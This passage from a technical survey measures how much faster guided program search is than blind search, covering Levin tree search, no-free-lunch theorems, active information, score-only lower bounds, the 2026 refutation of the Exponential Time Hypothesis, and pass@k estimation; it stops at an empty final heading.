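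The search reaches a solution after examining at most d/π positions, where d is the length of the solution path and π is its probability. Let c be this bound. When the search reaches the solution, every path it has explored has a d/π of at most c, so each path's length is at most c times its probability. Every position examined lies on an explored path followed to its end, so the number of positions is at most the sum of these paths' lengths. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so that sum is at most c.

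Suppose a puzzle offers four moves at each step and its only solution takes 30 moves. If all moves are equally likely, the bound is 30 × 4^30, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ positions. A policy that gives the right move a probability of 0.9 at each step reduces the bound to about 700. But if the policy gives just one of those moves a probability of 0.0001, the bound becomes about 9,000 times larger.

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The policy was a neural network that had learned by trial and error on other levels. With one attempt at each level and no search, the network solved about 669. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000 after examining 6.6 million positions in total. When all moves had equal probabilities and the limit was 100,000 positions per level, Levin tree search solved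 88 levels and examined 94 million positions.

The blind run left 912 levels unsolved, so solving every level would have taken more than 94 million positions, and the speedup is at least 14. The true speedup is larger, but we can't tell by how much because the blind run stopped at a limit on each level. Training the network took 3.5 billion steps, or 3.5 million for each test level, while the search it guided needed only about 6,600 positions per level. The speedup doesn't count training, which is reasonable only if the network is used to solve many more levels.

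The network's rare mistakes made the search much longer. Two levels accounted for nearly 60 percent of the positions examined. Mixing 1 percent random moves into the policy, so that no move had a probability near zero, cut the total to 5.0 million. LAMA, a planning program that doesn't use a learned policy, also solved every level and examined only 3.2 million positions.

The bound can also serve as the training objective. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) trained a simple policy to minimize d/π on solutions it had already found. On scrambled Rubik's cubes, the search then examined 498 positions on average. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and a systematic blind search from a random one would examine about half of them before reaching the solved state, so the speedup is about 4 × 10¹⁶, or 55 bits. DeepCubeA, an earlier neural solver, examined around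 600,000 positions, but it was looking for short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves compared with 81.7 for Levin tree search.

The search time of Levin tree search still depends on the product of the probabilities of a solution's steps, so long solutions can take a long time to find. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, reduce this time by starting a new search from every position the algorithm visits and dividing the time among these searches. If some of these positions complete useful subtasks, the search times for the subtasks add instead of multiplying, as when each dial of Simon's safe clicks separately. In the best case, a search of T steps with q such starting points shrinks to about q times the q-th root of T. With a trillion steps and four starting points, that is about 4,000 steps, ignoring constants.

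It is hard to know which positions deserve more time. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026), Tuero, Buro and colleagues combined a learned estimate of the distance to the goal with a method that finds clusters of connected positions. In CraftWorld, a game about gathering materials and making tools, their search examined 1,348 positions per problem, against 306,224 for the original algorithm. In Sokoban the difference was small, 1,736 against 1,914, and weighted A*, an older method with no policy, needed only 1,201. A language model can also supply the probabilities. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to a model's reasoning, treating each passage as a move.

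### Information and speed

Achille and Soatto use the same bound to work out how much speed a solver can gain from data. They treat a solution h as the whole path of steps that leads to an accepted answer. If the path has T(h) steps and the model gives it probability ν(h), finding it costs about T(h)/ν(h). After the model has learned from data D, the cost is T(h)/ν(h|D), where ν(h|D) is the new probability. The length of the path cancels out of the ratio:

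bits of speedup = log₂ ν(h|D) − log₂ ν(h).

If the data make the solution's code ten bits shorter, the search becomes 1,024 times faster. A good hint in a prompt can do the same, and a complete plan removes the search, leaving only the time needed to carry out the plan.

This much follows directly from Levin's bound. To find the most that data can contribute, Achille and Soatto consider an ideal code. The Kolmogorov complexity K(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h, and K(h|D) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can read D. The difference between them is the algorithmic mutual information:

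I(h:D) = K(h) − K(h|D).

For an ideal solver, this equals the bits of speedup, up to small terms. A real system can gain more if it starts with a poor code, because some of its learning makes up for the bad start. No general method can calculate K, so the theorem explains where speedup comes from but doesn't give its size for a particular system.

Achille and Soatto also show that the speedup from learning is limited. If the data and the new task come from the same source q, the data can help only by revealing something about q, so the bits of speedup can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest description of q. For example, if 50 bits describe the source completely, even unlimited data can't speed up an ideal solver by more than 50 bits, because a blind search could have guessed the description in about 2^50 tries. Learning can therefore help most when the source of the tasks is complex.

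Achille and Soatto argue that human language comes from a source with no such limit in practice. Studies of text suggest that the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n tokens grows roughly as n^0.8. If this also holds for solutions, the maximum speedup in bits grows as T(h)^0.8, and longer solutions gain more from learning. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 tokens of training data, but with those numbers their own formula gives only about half of the maximum speedup in bits.

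### Success without learning

A solver with unlimited computing time doesn't need to learn anything. Achille and Soatto give the example of chess, where a search through all possible continuations would eventually find the best move, so training matters only because it saves time. Suppose an untrained solver needs 2^50 steps for a task. If it is limited to 2^30 steps, it has to learn 20 bits about the solution, but if it is allowed 2^50, it can get a perfect score without learning anything. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant, and they conclude that tests should measure success per unit of time or computation. Their argument shows that brute force can replace learning given enough computation, but it is theoretical and doesn't show that present models have reached that point.

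The results also depend on how the solver searches. If it samples reasoning paths one at a time and runs each to the end, the search can take infinitely long on average, because a rare path may never stop. The solver has to divide its time among paths, as Levin search does, or cut paths off and restart on a suitable schedule.

The most important assumption is that the evaluator is reliable. Levin search stops at the first output that passes the check, and its guarantee covers only that. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator lets a 20-bit program pass without solving the task, while the shortest real solution has 60 bits. If both take equally long to run, the search will reach the 20-bit program about a trillion times sooner. Learning doesn't help if the training also rewards whatever passes. Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to tasks with a dependable check, such as proofs and programs with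 tests, and leave open the case in which the solver must learn what counts as success. Even a reliable score may not be enough if it is graded and nobody knows the maximum, because the solver then also has to predict whether further search is worthwhile.

### Search effort as a scale of difficulty

The cost of Levin search can also describe tasks, without reference to any particular solver. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the computing steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. Leaving verification aside, this is the smallest value of

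L(π) + log₂ S(π)

among acceptable policies π, where L is the policy's length in bits and S is the average number of steps it takes per trial. The formula has the same form as Kt, so the tasks with 20-bit and 60-bit solutions would have difficulties of about 30 and 70.

A policy is acceptable if its average score reaches a chosen threshold, and the threshold can change which kind of solution a task requires. In one task given to dolphins and sea lions, the subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. Hernández-Orallo wrote a program that picks 100 random points on each panel, notes how many land on a dot, and chooses the panel with fewer hits. It is right in about 87 percent of trials without counting the dots, and in about 75 percent with ten points instead of 100. Many animal studies accept 80 percent as success, so the 100-point program would pass. A threshold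 of 95 percent would rule it out and might require a longer program that recognises and counts the dots.

The trials also have to vary. If the same two panels appeared every time, the policy "choose left" might score perfectly, and the task would be very easy. When the trials vary, chance affects the results, so verifying a policy takes repeated trials. If a policy is right 85 percent of the time, it takes more than 100 trials to show with reasonable confidence that its accuracy is above 80 percent. Hernández-Orallo adds this verification effort to the task's difficulty.

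On such a scale, a system's ability is the range of difficulties it can handle. One system might solve nearly every task up to a difficulty of 40 and almost none above 50, while another keeps succeeding up to 70. Unlike speedup, this measure doesn't depend on how much computation the system uses. Hernández-Orallo's tests record only whether the system acts correctly within the time allowed, so a system that succeeds by brute force on fast hardware gets the same result as one that needs little search.

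## What limits the speedup a system can reach?

Any search has to test at least one candidate, so a system's speedup in candidates can't be larger than the number that blind search tests on average. If one candidate in 10 million is a solution, the limit is 10 million, or 23.3 bits, and only a system that is right on its first try reaches it. Setting a stricter limit requires a proof that no method of some kind can do better. Levin's bound doesn't provide one, because it only guarantees that a search need not take longer than a certain time. The proven limits apply to averages over all possible problems, or to methods that learn about a task only from their candidates' scores. For methods that examine the problem itself, the main limits are conjectures, and AI systems refuted one of the best known in October 2026.

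### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods over every problem that a search space allows. A problem f gives each candidate in a finite space X a score from a finite set Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A method a picks each new candidate by looking at the candidates it has already tried and their scores, and it never tries one twice. Let d be a sequence of m scores, and P(d | f, m, a) the probability that the method sees exactly this sequence in its first m tries. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

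Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all problems f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen, such as the number of tries before the first success, therefore has the same average for every method. That includes blind search without repeats.

Three candidates, A, B and C, can each pass (1) or fail (0), which gives eight possible problems. One method tries the candidates in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, A, B.

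| Scores of A, B, C | Tries needed, order A, B, C | Tries needed, order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no solution | no solution |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Reacting to the scores doesn't help either. Whatever A scored, B passes in exactly half of the problems that are still possible, so A's score carries no information about B's. Wolpert and Macready point out that, for the same reason, a method that always moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than a method that always moves towards lower scores.

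A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse on the rest. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from good results on a few sample problems. In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how their methods get around the theorem.

The explanation is usually that real problems are a very unusual selection from all possible ones. Suppose the candidates are the 2^60 programs that are 60 bits long. There are 2^(2^60) ways to divide them into passes and failures. But an evaluator is itself a program, and all the evaluators that fit in a megabyte can produce only about 2^8,000,000 of these divisions. Almost every other division can be specified only by listing the result for each candidate, which takes about 144,000 terabytes, and nobody poses problems like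 that. Wolpert and Macready make the more general point that a method's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to meet, and that all methods have the same average performance when all problems are equally likely.

A short evaluator doesn't guarantee that a search can exploit the pattern, though. A program that checks a password against a scrambled copy is short, but its designers chose the scrambling so that a nearly correct guess scores no better than a random one.

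### Active information and the search for a search

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, proposed a way of accounting for a method's advantage in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If blind search succeeds with probability p within a given number of tries, and a system succeeds with probability q within the same number, then

active information = log₂(q/p).

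The system from the first section tests 2,000 candidates per run and succeeds in half of its runs. Blind search would succeed within 2,000 tries with a probability of about 0.0002, so the system's active information is log₂(0.5/0.0002), or 11.3 bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of its speedup of 2,500. The two measures no longer agree when the budget is large. With 30 million tries, blind search succeeds about 95 percent of the time, so even a perfect system has less than 0.1 bits of active information, although the larger budget does not reduce its speedup.

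In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks asked how hard it is to find a good search method by picking methods blindly. In the simplest version of their argument, a method gets one try and is described by its probability of landing on each candidate. If the choice among methods favours no candidate over another, the average probability of success over all methods is p, the same as for blind search. At most a fraction p/q of the methods can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. Picking such a method blindly therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of luck, which is as much as the active information it supplies.

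Finding a good search method blindly can take far more information than the method provides. If one of eight boxes holds a prize, a method that finds it half the time has 2 bits of active information. When every way of assigning probabilities to the boxes is equally likely, only one method in 128 does at least that well, so finding one blindly takes 7 bits.

Dembski had already used the no free lunch theorem to argue for intelligent design in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He and Marks later used active information in a similar way. They argued that evolution can succeed only if the fitness landscape, the relation between an organism's genes and its reproductive success, already contains information about good solutions. A search for a suitable landscape would need information too, so they concluded that the information must ultimately come from an intelligence.

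Critics have mostly attacked the way this argument applies the theorems to biology. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out in 2007 that if you average over all fitness landscapes, a single mutation is no safer than replacing the whole genome with random letters. In real organisms, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to the later argument in 2015. They pointed out that most of the "searches" in the theorem have nothing to do with organisms that reproduce, and that once fitter organisms leave more offspring, the process already does much better than blind search. They added that ordinary physics tends to produce smooth landscapes, because most things interact strongly with only a few others. Wolpert reviewed the 2002 book and found its use of his theorem too vague to support its conclusions.

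The critics have the better case. The p/q bound is correct, but it applies to methods drawn at random, and neither evolution nor an engineer gets a method that way. Active information is still useful for bookkeeping in program search, where people do choose the search space and the evaluator.

### Search by score alone

Silva proved a lower bound that applies to single problems instead of averages. It covers every method that learns about a candidate only through its score, including evolutionary search, simulated annealing and Levin search. A candidate program has a number of fields, such as the operation at each step, and each field can take d values. Starting from a poor candidate, a set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score, while some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest coupled set. In the worst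 case, the number of candidates that a method has to score before it finds an improvement is at least proportional to

(d − 1)^κ / m,

where m is the number of ways of setting the coupled fields that improve the score.

In the proof, an opponent chooses where the improvements are. Until all κ fields have changed, every score equals the starting score, so the scores give no information about where the improvements are. There are (d − 1)^κ ways to change all κ fields, and the opponent can make the m improvements the last ones the method tries. For Simon's ten-dial safe, κ is 10 and the bound is about 99¹⁰, or 9 × 10¹⁹ tries. For the defective safe with clicking dials, κ is 1.

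Silva also describes a class of programs for which the cost is exact. A program has k fields with two possible values each, divided into blocks of κ fields, and the score shows how many blocks are right before the first wrong one. The method works through the blocks in order. For each block it makes (2^κ − 1)/2 wrong guesses on average, and one last try confirms the whole program, so the expected number of tries is

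1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2.

The table gives the result for 20 fields. The last column compares it with blind search without repeats, which takes about 524,000 tries.

| Coupling width κ | Expected tries by the best score-only method | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 47,700 (15.5 bits) |
| 2 | 16 | 32,800 (15.0 bits) |
| 5 | 63 | 8,300 (13.0 bits) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 (9.0 bits) |
| 20 | about 524,000 | 1 (0 bits) |

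All five rows have the same search space and density of solutions. If each field affects the score, 11 tries are enough, but if the score doesn't change until all 20 fields are right, no method that relies only on the score can beat blind search.

A system can reduce the coupling by restating the problem, for example in a language where one instruction does the work of several. Silva's conservation law limits how much this can save. Let R be the length in bits of the shortest description of the restatement, S the number of candidates that the system must still score in the worst case, N the length of the target sequence, and K the length of the shortest program that produces it. Then

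R + log₂ S ≥ c × K − (a term that grows with log N),

where c depends on the number of possible operations and is 0.995 in Silva's system. Each bit of built-in structure therefore saves at most one bit of search. If the shortest program has 60 bits and the system's builder supplies 20 bits of structure, about 2^40 candidates remain, ignoring the smaller terms. Achille and Soatto's account of learning has the same exchange rate.

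The law holds only when candidates are scored solely on whether they reproduce the whole target exactly. Exactly one program may do so, and describing it must take as many bits as picking one candidate out of the search space. The restatement must also be of moderate size and preserve both the scores and the pattern of coupling. Many practical tasks break these conditions because they have several solutions or give credit for partial progress. In those tasks, a little structure can save much more search than the law allows.

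Silva also built a program finder and ran it for ten minutes on each of 3,914 sequences, drawn from a catalogue of integer sequences and from simple cellular automata. A successful program had to be shorter than the terms it reproduced and also predict later terms that the search had not seen. The finder succeeded on 2,383 sequences, or 61 percent, but many sequences were duplicates. It solved 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29 percent.

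No success came later than 587 seconds, and only six failures ended between the slowest success in their group and the ten-minute limit. Silva sees this gap as a sign that search time grows exponentially, since successes would be spread right up to the limit if it rose gradually. The evidence is weak because the finder's stages have their own deadlines, which affect the timing. The times also span fewer than six doublings while program lengths span 110 bits, so their range is too narrow to show search time doubling with every bit.

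### Reading the problem instead of the score

The score-only bound doesn't apply to a system that works out part of the answer from the task itself. Silva gives an example where this makes an enormous difference. A program starts from a known number and, at each step, doubles the current number and subtracts either 0 or 1. The unknown fields are the numbers it subtracts. Suppose it starts from 5, takes three steps and outputs 34. Without subtraction, the output would have been 40. The difference is 6, which is 110 in binary, so the program subtracted 1, then 1, then 0.

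Silva chooses the numbers so that every wrong program scores zero. With 20 steps, a search that uses only the score needs about 524,000 tries on average, while working out the answer from the first output takes a few arithmetic operations per step.

Methods that read structure are limited in a different way, because they work only where they can recognise the structure. Silva proves that the method his finder uses to infer structure misses almost all the sequences that some kinds of program can produce. A broader limit applies if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In that case, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all of a certain family of sequences, even though a short, fast program can produce each one. A method is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptography relies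 on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem in which computer scientists have most closely studied how much faster a program can be if it uses the details of a problem instead of searching blindly. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with up to three variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments. But a clause with three variables rules out one of the eight ways to set them, so a program can try only the other seven before moving on to the next clause. This takes at most about 7^(n/3) = 1.913^n branches, which for 100 variables is 86 times fewer than 2^100. Better algorithms had reduced the base to about 1.307 by 2026. With that base, 100 variables take about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead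 of 10³⁰, a speedup of about 2^61, or 61 bits.

All of these algorithms still take exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, better algorithms could lower the base of the exponential, but not below 2^c, which is greater than 1.

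AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's size, the running time is

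2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so no constant c works. Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both results have computer-checked proofs. Simpler proofs followed within days. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reports an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively.

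The improvement grows too slowly with formula size to matter in practice. Squaring the number of variables cuts the exponent per variable by a factor of only about 1.4, or less once the log log n term counts. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) covers a related task, counting how many assignments satisfy each number of clauses. It lowers the size at which the new method beats the best older ones from about 2^68,364 clauses to 2^1,016, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat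 the solvers people use in practice.

It doesn't speed up every search either. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take about 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the saving disappears, as Computational Complexity explains. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the saving to every computation that guesses an answer and checks it on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer. But the saving depends on the total number of steps T, not on the number of guessed bits. If a search has to find a 60-bit program and each test takes a billion steps, blind search needs at most 2^60 tests, so a method whose exponent is slightly smaller than a billion is no improvement.

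*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. The paper shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent exceeds every such n^c for large enough n. Researchers had used ETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems, and the paper recovers many of these bounds with slightly smaller exponents. The recovered bounds are still conditional, since nobody has proved the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

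Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Most computer scientists expect it has none. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons: many people have looked for such an algorithm without success, and finding one would mean that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, could be solved in polynomial time. The first reason also applied to ETH until October 2026. The second is stronger because the consequences would be so much greater. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method exists for finding any program that is short, runs quickly and has a fast test for correctness, and the method's speedup over blind search would grow exponentially with the program's length.

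## How is the cost of a blind search estimated when it cannot be run?

Without running a blind search to the end, researchers can estimate in several ways how much computation it would need. The methods that work for the rarest solutions depend on the most assumptions.

### Counting successes in a random sample

*AutoML-Zero* (Real et al.) uses the simplest method, which estimates the density of successful candidates by dividing the number of successes, c, by the number of random candidates tested, N. The typical relative error is about 1/√c, or about 30 percent with ten successes and 10 percent with a hundred. After a single success, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.025/N to 5.6/N, a 220-fold range.

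The expected number of samples needed doubles each time the fraction of programs that succeed halves. At *AutoML-Zero*'s top speed of 10,000 programs a second, one processor core would take about 32 years to find ten successes if one program in a trillion succeeds.

A sample with no successes still gives a lower limit on how many tries a blind search needs on average. If the density of solutions is p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/N. So with 95 percent confidence, the density is below 3/N and a blind search needs more than N/3 tries on average. For example, if 30 million blind tries find nothing and a system succeeds after 2,000 on average, the blind search needs at least 10 million tries and the speedup is at least 5,000. The sample gives no upper limit, so the true speedup could be 5,001 or 10⁵⁰.

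### Calculating from a complete list

If a search space is small enough to test every candidate once, the results of random search follow by calculation. Willemsen (2026), in *Tuning the tuner*, applies this to auto-tuning, in which software looks for the settings that make a program run fastest on a given processor. Rank all N configurations from worst (1) to best (N). If random search tries f of them without repeats, the expected rank of the best one found is

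f(N + 1)/(f + 1).

If random search tries 99 of 10,000 configurations, the best one it finds ranks about 100th on average. Calculating this rank for each number of tries and looking up the running time at that rank gives the whole random-search curve. In Willemsen's tests, the calculated curve closely followed the results of 500 actual random searches. The actual searches took slightly longer because the calculation leaves out the time spent choosing each configuration.

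Solving the formula for f gives the number of tries at which random search should reach rank r:

f = r/(N + 1 − r).

Willemsen uses this to set the budget for comparing search methods. As a rule of thumb, the target lies 97.5 percent of the way from the median configuration to the best. If the median takes 10 milliseconds and the best takes 2, the target is 2.2 milliseconds. If 25 of the 10,000 configurations meet that target, r is 9,976 and f is about 400.

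This is close to the blind cost defined earlier, (N + 1)/(M + 1) for M solutions, which gives 385. The two differ more when solutions are rarer. For the single best configuration, Willemsen's formula gives 10,000 tries, while random search without repeats needs 5,000 on average. The formula gives the number of tries at which the average rank of the best configuration found so far reaches the target, which differs from the average number of tries needed to reach it.

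The obvious limit is size. Listing all 60-bit programs would mean testing about 10¹⁸ of them.

### Splitting a rare success into stages

When the evaluator gives graded scores, a method called multilevel splitting can estimate a very small density from a modest number of tests. It writes the density as a product,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where each factor is the share of candidates above one score threshold that also pass the next. The procedure is:

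1. Draw 1,000 random candidates and set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach.
2. Copy these survivors until there are 1,000 candidates again.
3. Make a series of random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes its score below the threshold.
4. Set a new threshold and repeat, until the threshold reaches the score that counts as a solution.

Seven stages at one in ten each give a density of one in 10 million. With 20 changes per copy, the estimate takes about 121,000 tests. If the changes mix the candidates thoroughly, the error is about 25 percent. Plain sampling would need about 160 million tests to be as accurate.

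Splitting fails when the scores don't show whether a candidate is getting closer to a solution. It would work on Simon's safe, where each dial clicks when set correctly, but an intact safe has no clicks to use as intermediate thresholds. If most solutions lie near candidates with poor early scores, most runs will discard those candidates, underestimate the density of solutions and so overstate the speedup.

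Splitting uses scores, so it is not a blind search, and in this example it finds solutions within 121,000 tests. A system that needs 2,000 tests is 5,000 times faster than blind search but only about 60 times faster than this simple procedure.

### Extrapolating from easier versions

Another approach is to measure the density of solutions on small versions of a task and extrapolate. If each extra step in the solution makes solutions rarer by a constant factor, then log₂(1/p) rises linearly with the number of steps. Suppose the sampled densities are one in 2,000 for four-step tasks, one in 30,000 for five and one in 450,000 for six. Each extra step multiplies the expected number of blind tries by 15, so a ten-step task should take 450,000 × 15⁴, or about 23 billion tries.

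A small error in the factor compounds with each step. If the factor is really 18, the ten-step estimate is too low by a factor of 2, and an estimate for 26 steps would be too low by a factor of 38. The line may also bend, for instance if longer tasks allow a shortcut that shorter ones don't.

Extrapolation is safer when the harder version differs only in taking longer to test. *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) searched about 52,000 short programs that reward a learning agent for exploring. In the shortest test, the agent had 2,500 steps in a simulated room, and about 0.5 percent of programs clearly did better than the rest. The 2,000 best programs were then tested in two other simulated environments, which took 37,500 and 50,000 steps. More than 90 percent of the programs with clearly good scores in the room also did well there. This suggests that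 at least 0.45 percent of all the programs would do well in the harder environments, so a blind search would need at most about 220 tries to find one. But the programs were no longer than before, so this result gives little support for extrapolating to tasks that need longer ones.

### Using the length of a known solution

If a known solution is L bits long, a blind search that writes random bits needs at most 2^L tries on average. This upper bound requires no sampling, and any other solutions can only reduce the average.

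Successive versions of a proof released in November 2026 show how loose this limit can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a readable one and a compact one of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the theorem statements are identical to the originals and that the compact edition passed all the computer checks.

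The table combines line counts from *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) and *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report. The last column assumes 100 bits per line and, for the rewritten editions, excludes comments and blank lines, which is why some published counts are higher.

| Version | Lines | Upper limit on blind cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,507,967 | 2^(1.75 billion) |
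| Original after community trimming | 13,737,791 | 2^(1.37 billion) |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 2^(30 million) |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 2^(7.6 million) |

In five days the limit fell by a factor with more than 500 million digits. Any speedup calculated from the original length would have fallen by the same factor, although the theorem and the work that went into finding the first proof had not changed.

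A solution that is hard to shorten may still be much longer than the shortest possible one. Jay reports that automated removal of unused code could cut only about 8 percent of the original, yet the rewrite cut more than 99 percent. Dehaye found that the readable edition then hardly shrank over more than 2,000 further changes, and took this as a sign that the effort was stuck rather than finished.

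The length also depends on what the search starts with. Both proofs build on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The original proof was about seven times the size of Mathlib, so Mathlib must have about 2.5 million lines, over 30 times as many as the compact proof. A blind search that also had to write the relevant parts of Mathlib would have a much higher limit.

A lower limit has to come from a different method, and random sampling doesn't help much. Even if 10²⁰ random proofs had all failed, we could conclude only that the blind cost is above about 2^65. For this theorem, it could be anywhere between that and 2^(7.6 million).

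### Estimating the system's own cost

The system's side of the ratio needs statistics too. If a system draws candidates independently and each succeeds with probability s, it needs 1/s tries on average and its speedup is s/p. Tests of language models often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated n programs for each problem, counted the c that passed, and used

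pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain at least one success. With 200 programs and 4 successes, pass@100 is 0.94.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − s)^k instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. With the observed rate of 0.02, this formula gives 0.87. The curve flattens as s rises, so underestimating s lowers the result more than overestimating s by the same amount raises it.

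*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that an n of two to four times k is enough. Evolutionary search breaks the independence assumption because each new candidate depends on earlier scores, so n and c have to count whole runs.

For graded scores, the matching quantity is the expected best of k runs. If the n observed scores are sorted from lowest to highest as x₁ to xₙ, the i-th score is the best of a random group of k with probability C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k). The expected best is the sum of each score times its probability. For example, if five runs score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the expected best of two is 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 60. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare search budgets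 without rerunning the searches. The estimate becomes unreliable as k approaches n, because a single lucky run then determines it.

### Heavy tails and restarts

Averaging success probabilities over tasks can greatly underestimate the number of attempts needed. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The average probability is 0.36, which suggests about three attempts per problem. The true average is 69 attempts, almost all of them due to the hardest problem.

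*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to predict success over many attempts from a small sample. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and the paper shows that this fit can follow the wrong trend. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates for the first ten attempts, and extending it alone to 10,000 attempts predicts that 0.009 percent of problems will remain unsolved. The true figure is 0.8 percent, because the second term shrinks far more slowly.

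Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution with parameters α and β to the problems' success probabilities. Their predictions came much closer to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Under this distribution, the average number of attempts needed per problem is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. A low α means many problems have success probabilities near zero. If α is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the unsolved share only about tenfold. The average logarithm of the number of attempts needed stays finite, which is a good reason to average bits of speedup over tasks instead of the raw ratios.

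Search times can vary just as much within one task. Suppose half of a system's runs succeed after 100 tries, while the rest start badly and take a million. The average is about 500,000 tries. If the system abandons every run after 100 tries and starts again, it needs two runs on average, or 200 tries. With a limit of t tries per run,

expected cost = (average tries used per run) / (probability that a run succeeds within t).

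Restarting a search helps only when a long run is less likely to succeed than a new one. It doesn't help blind sampling with replacement, because every try has the same chance of success. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) divided 200 candidates among one, two, five or ten separate evolutionary runs. On a numerically difficult version of the task, all four divisions gave similar results, with one run and ten runs doing best.

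### Runs that never succeed

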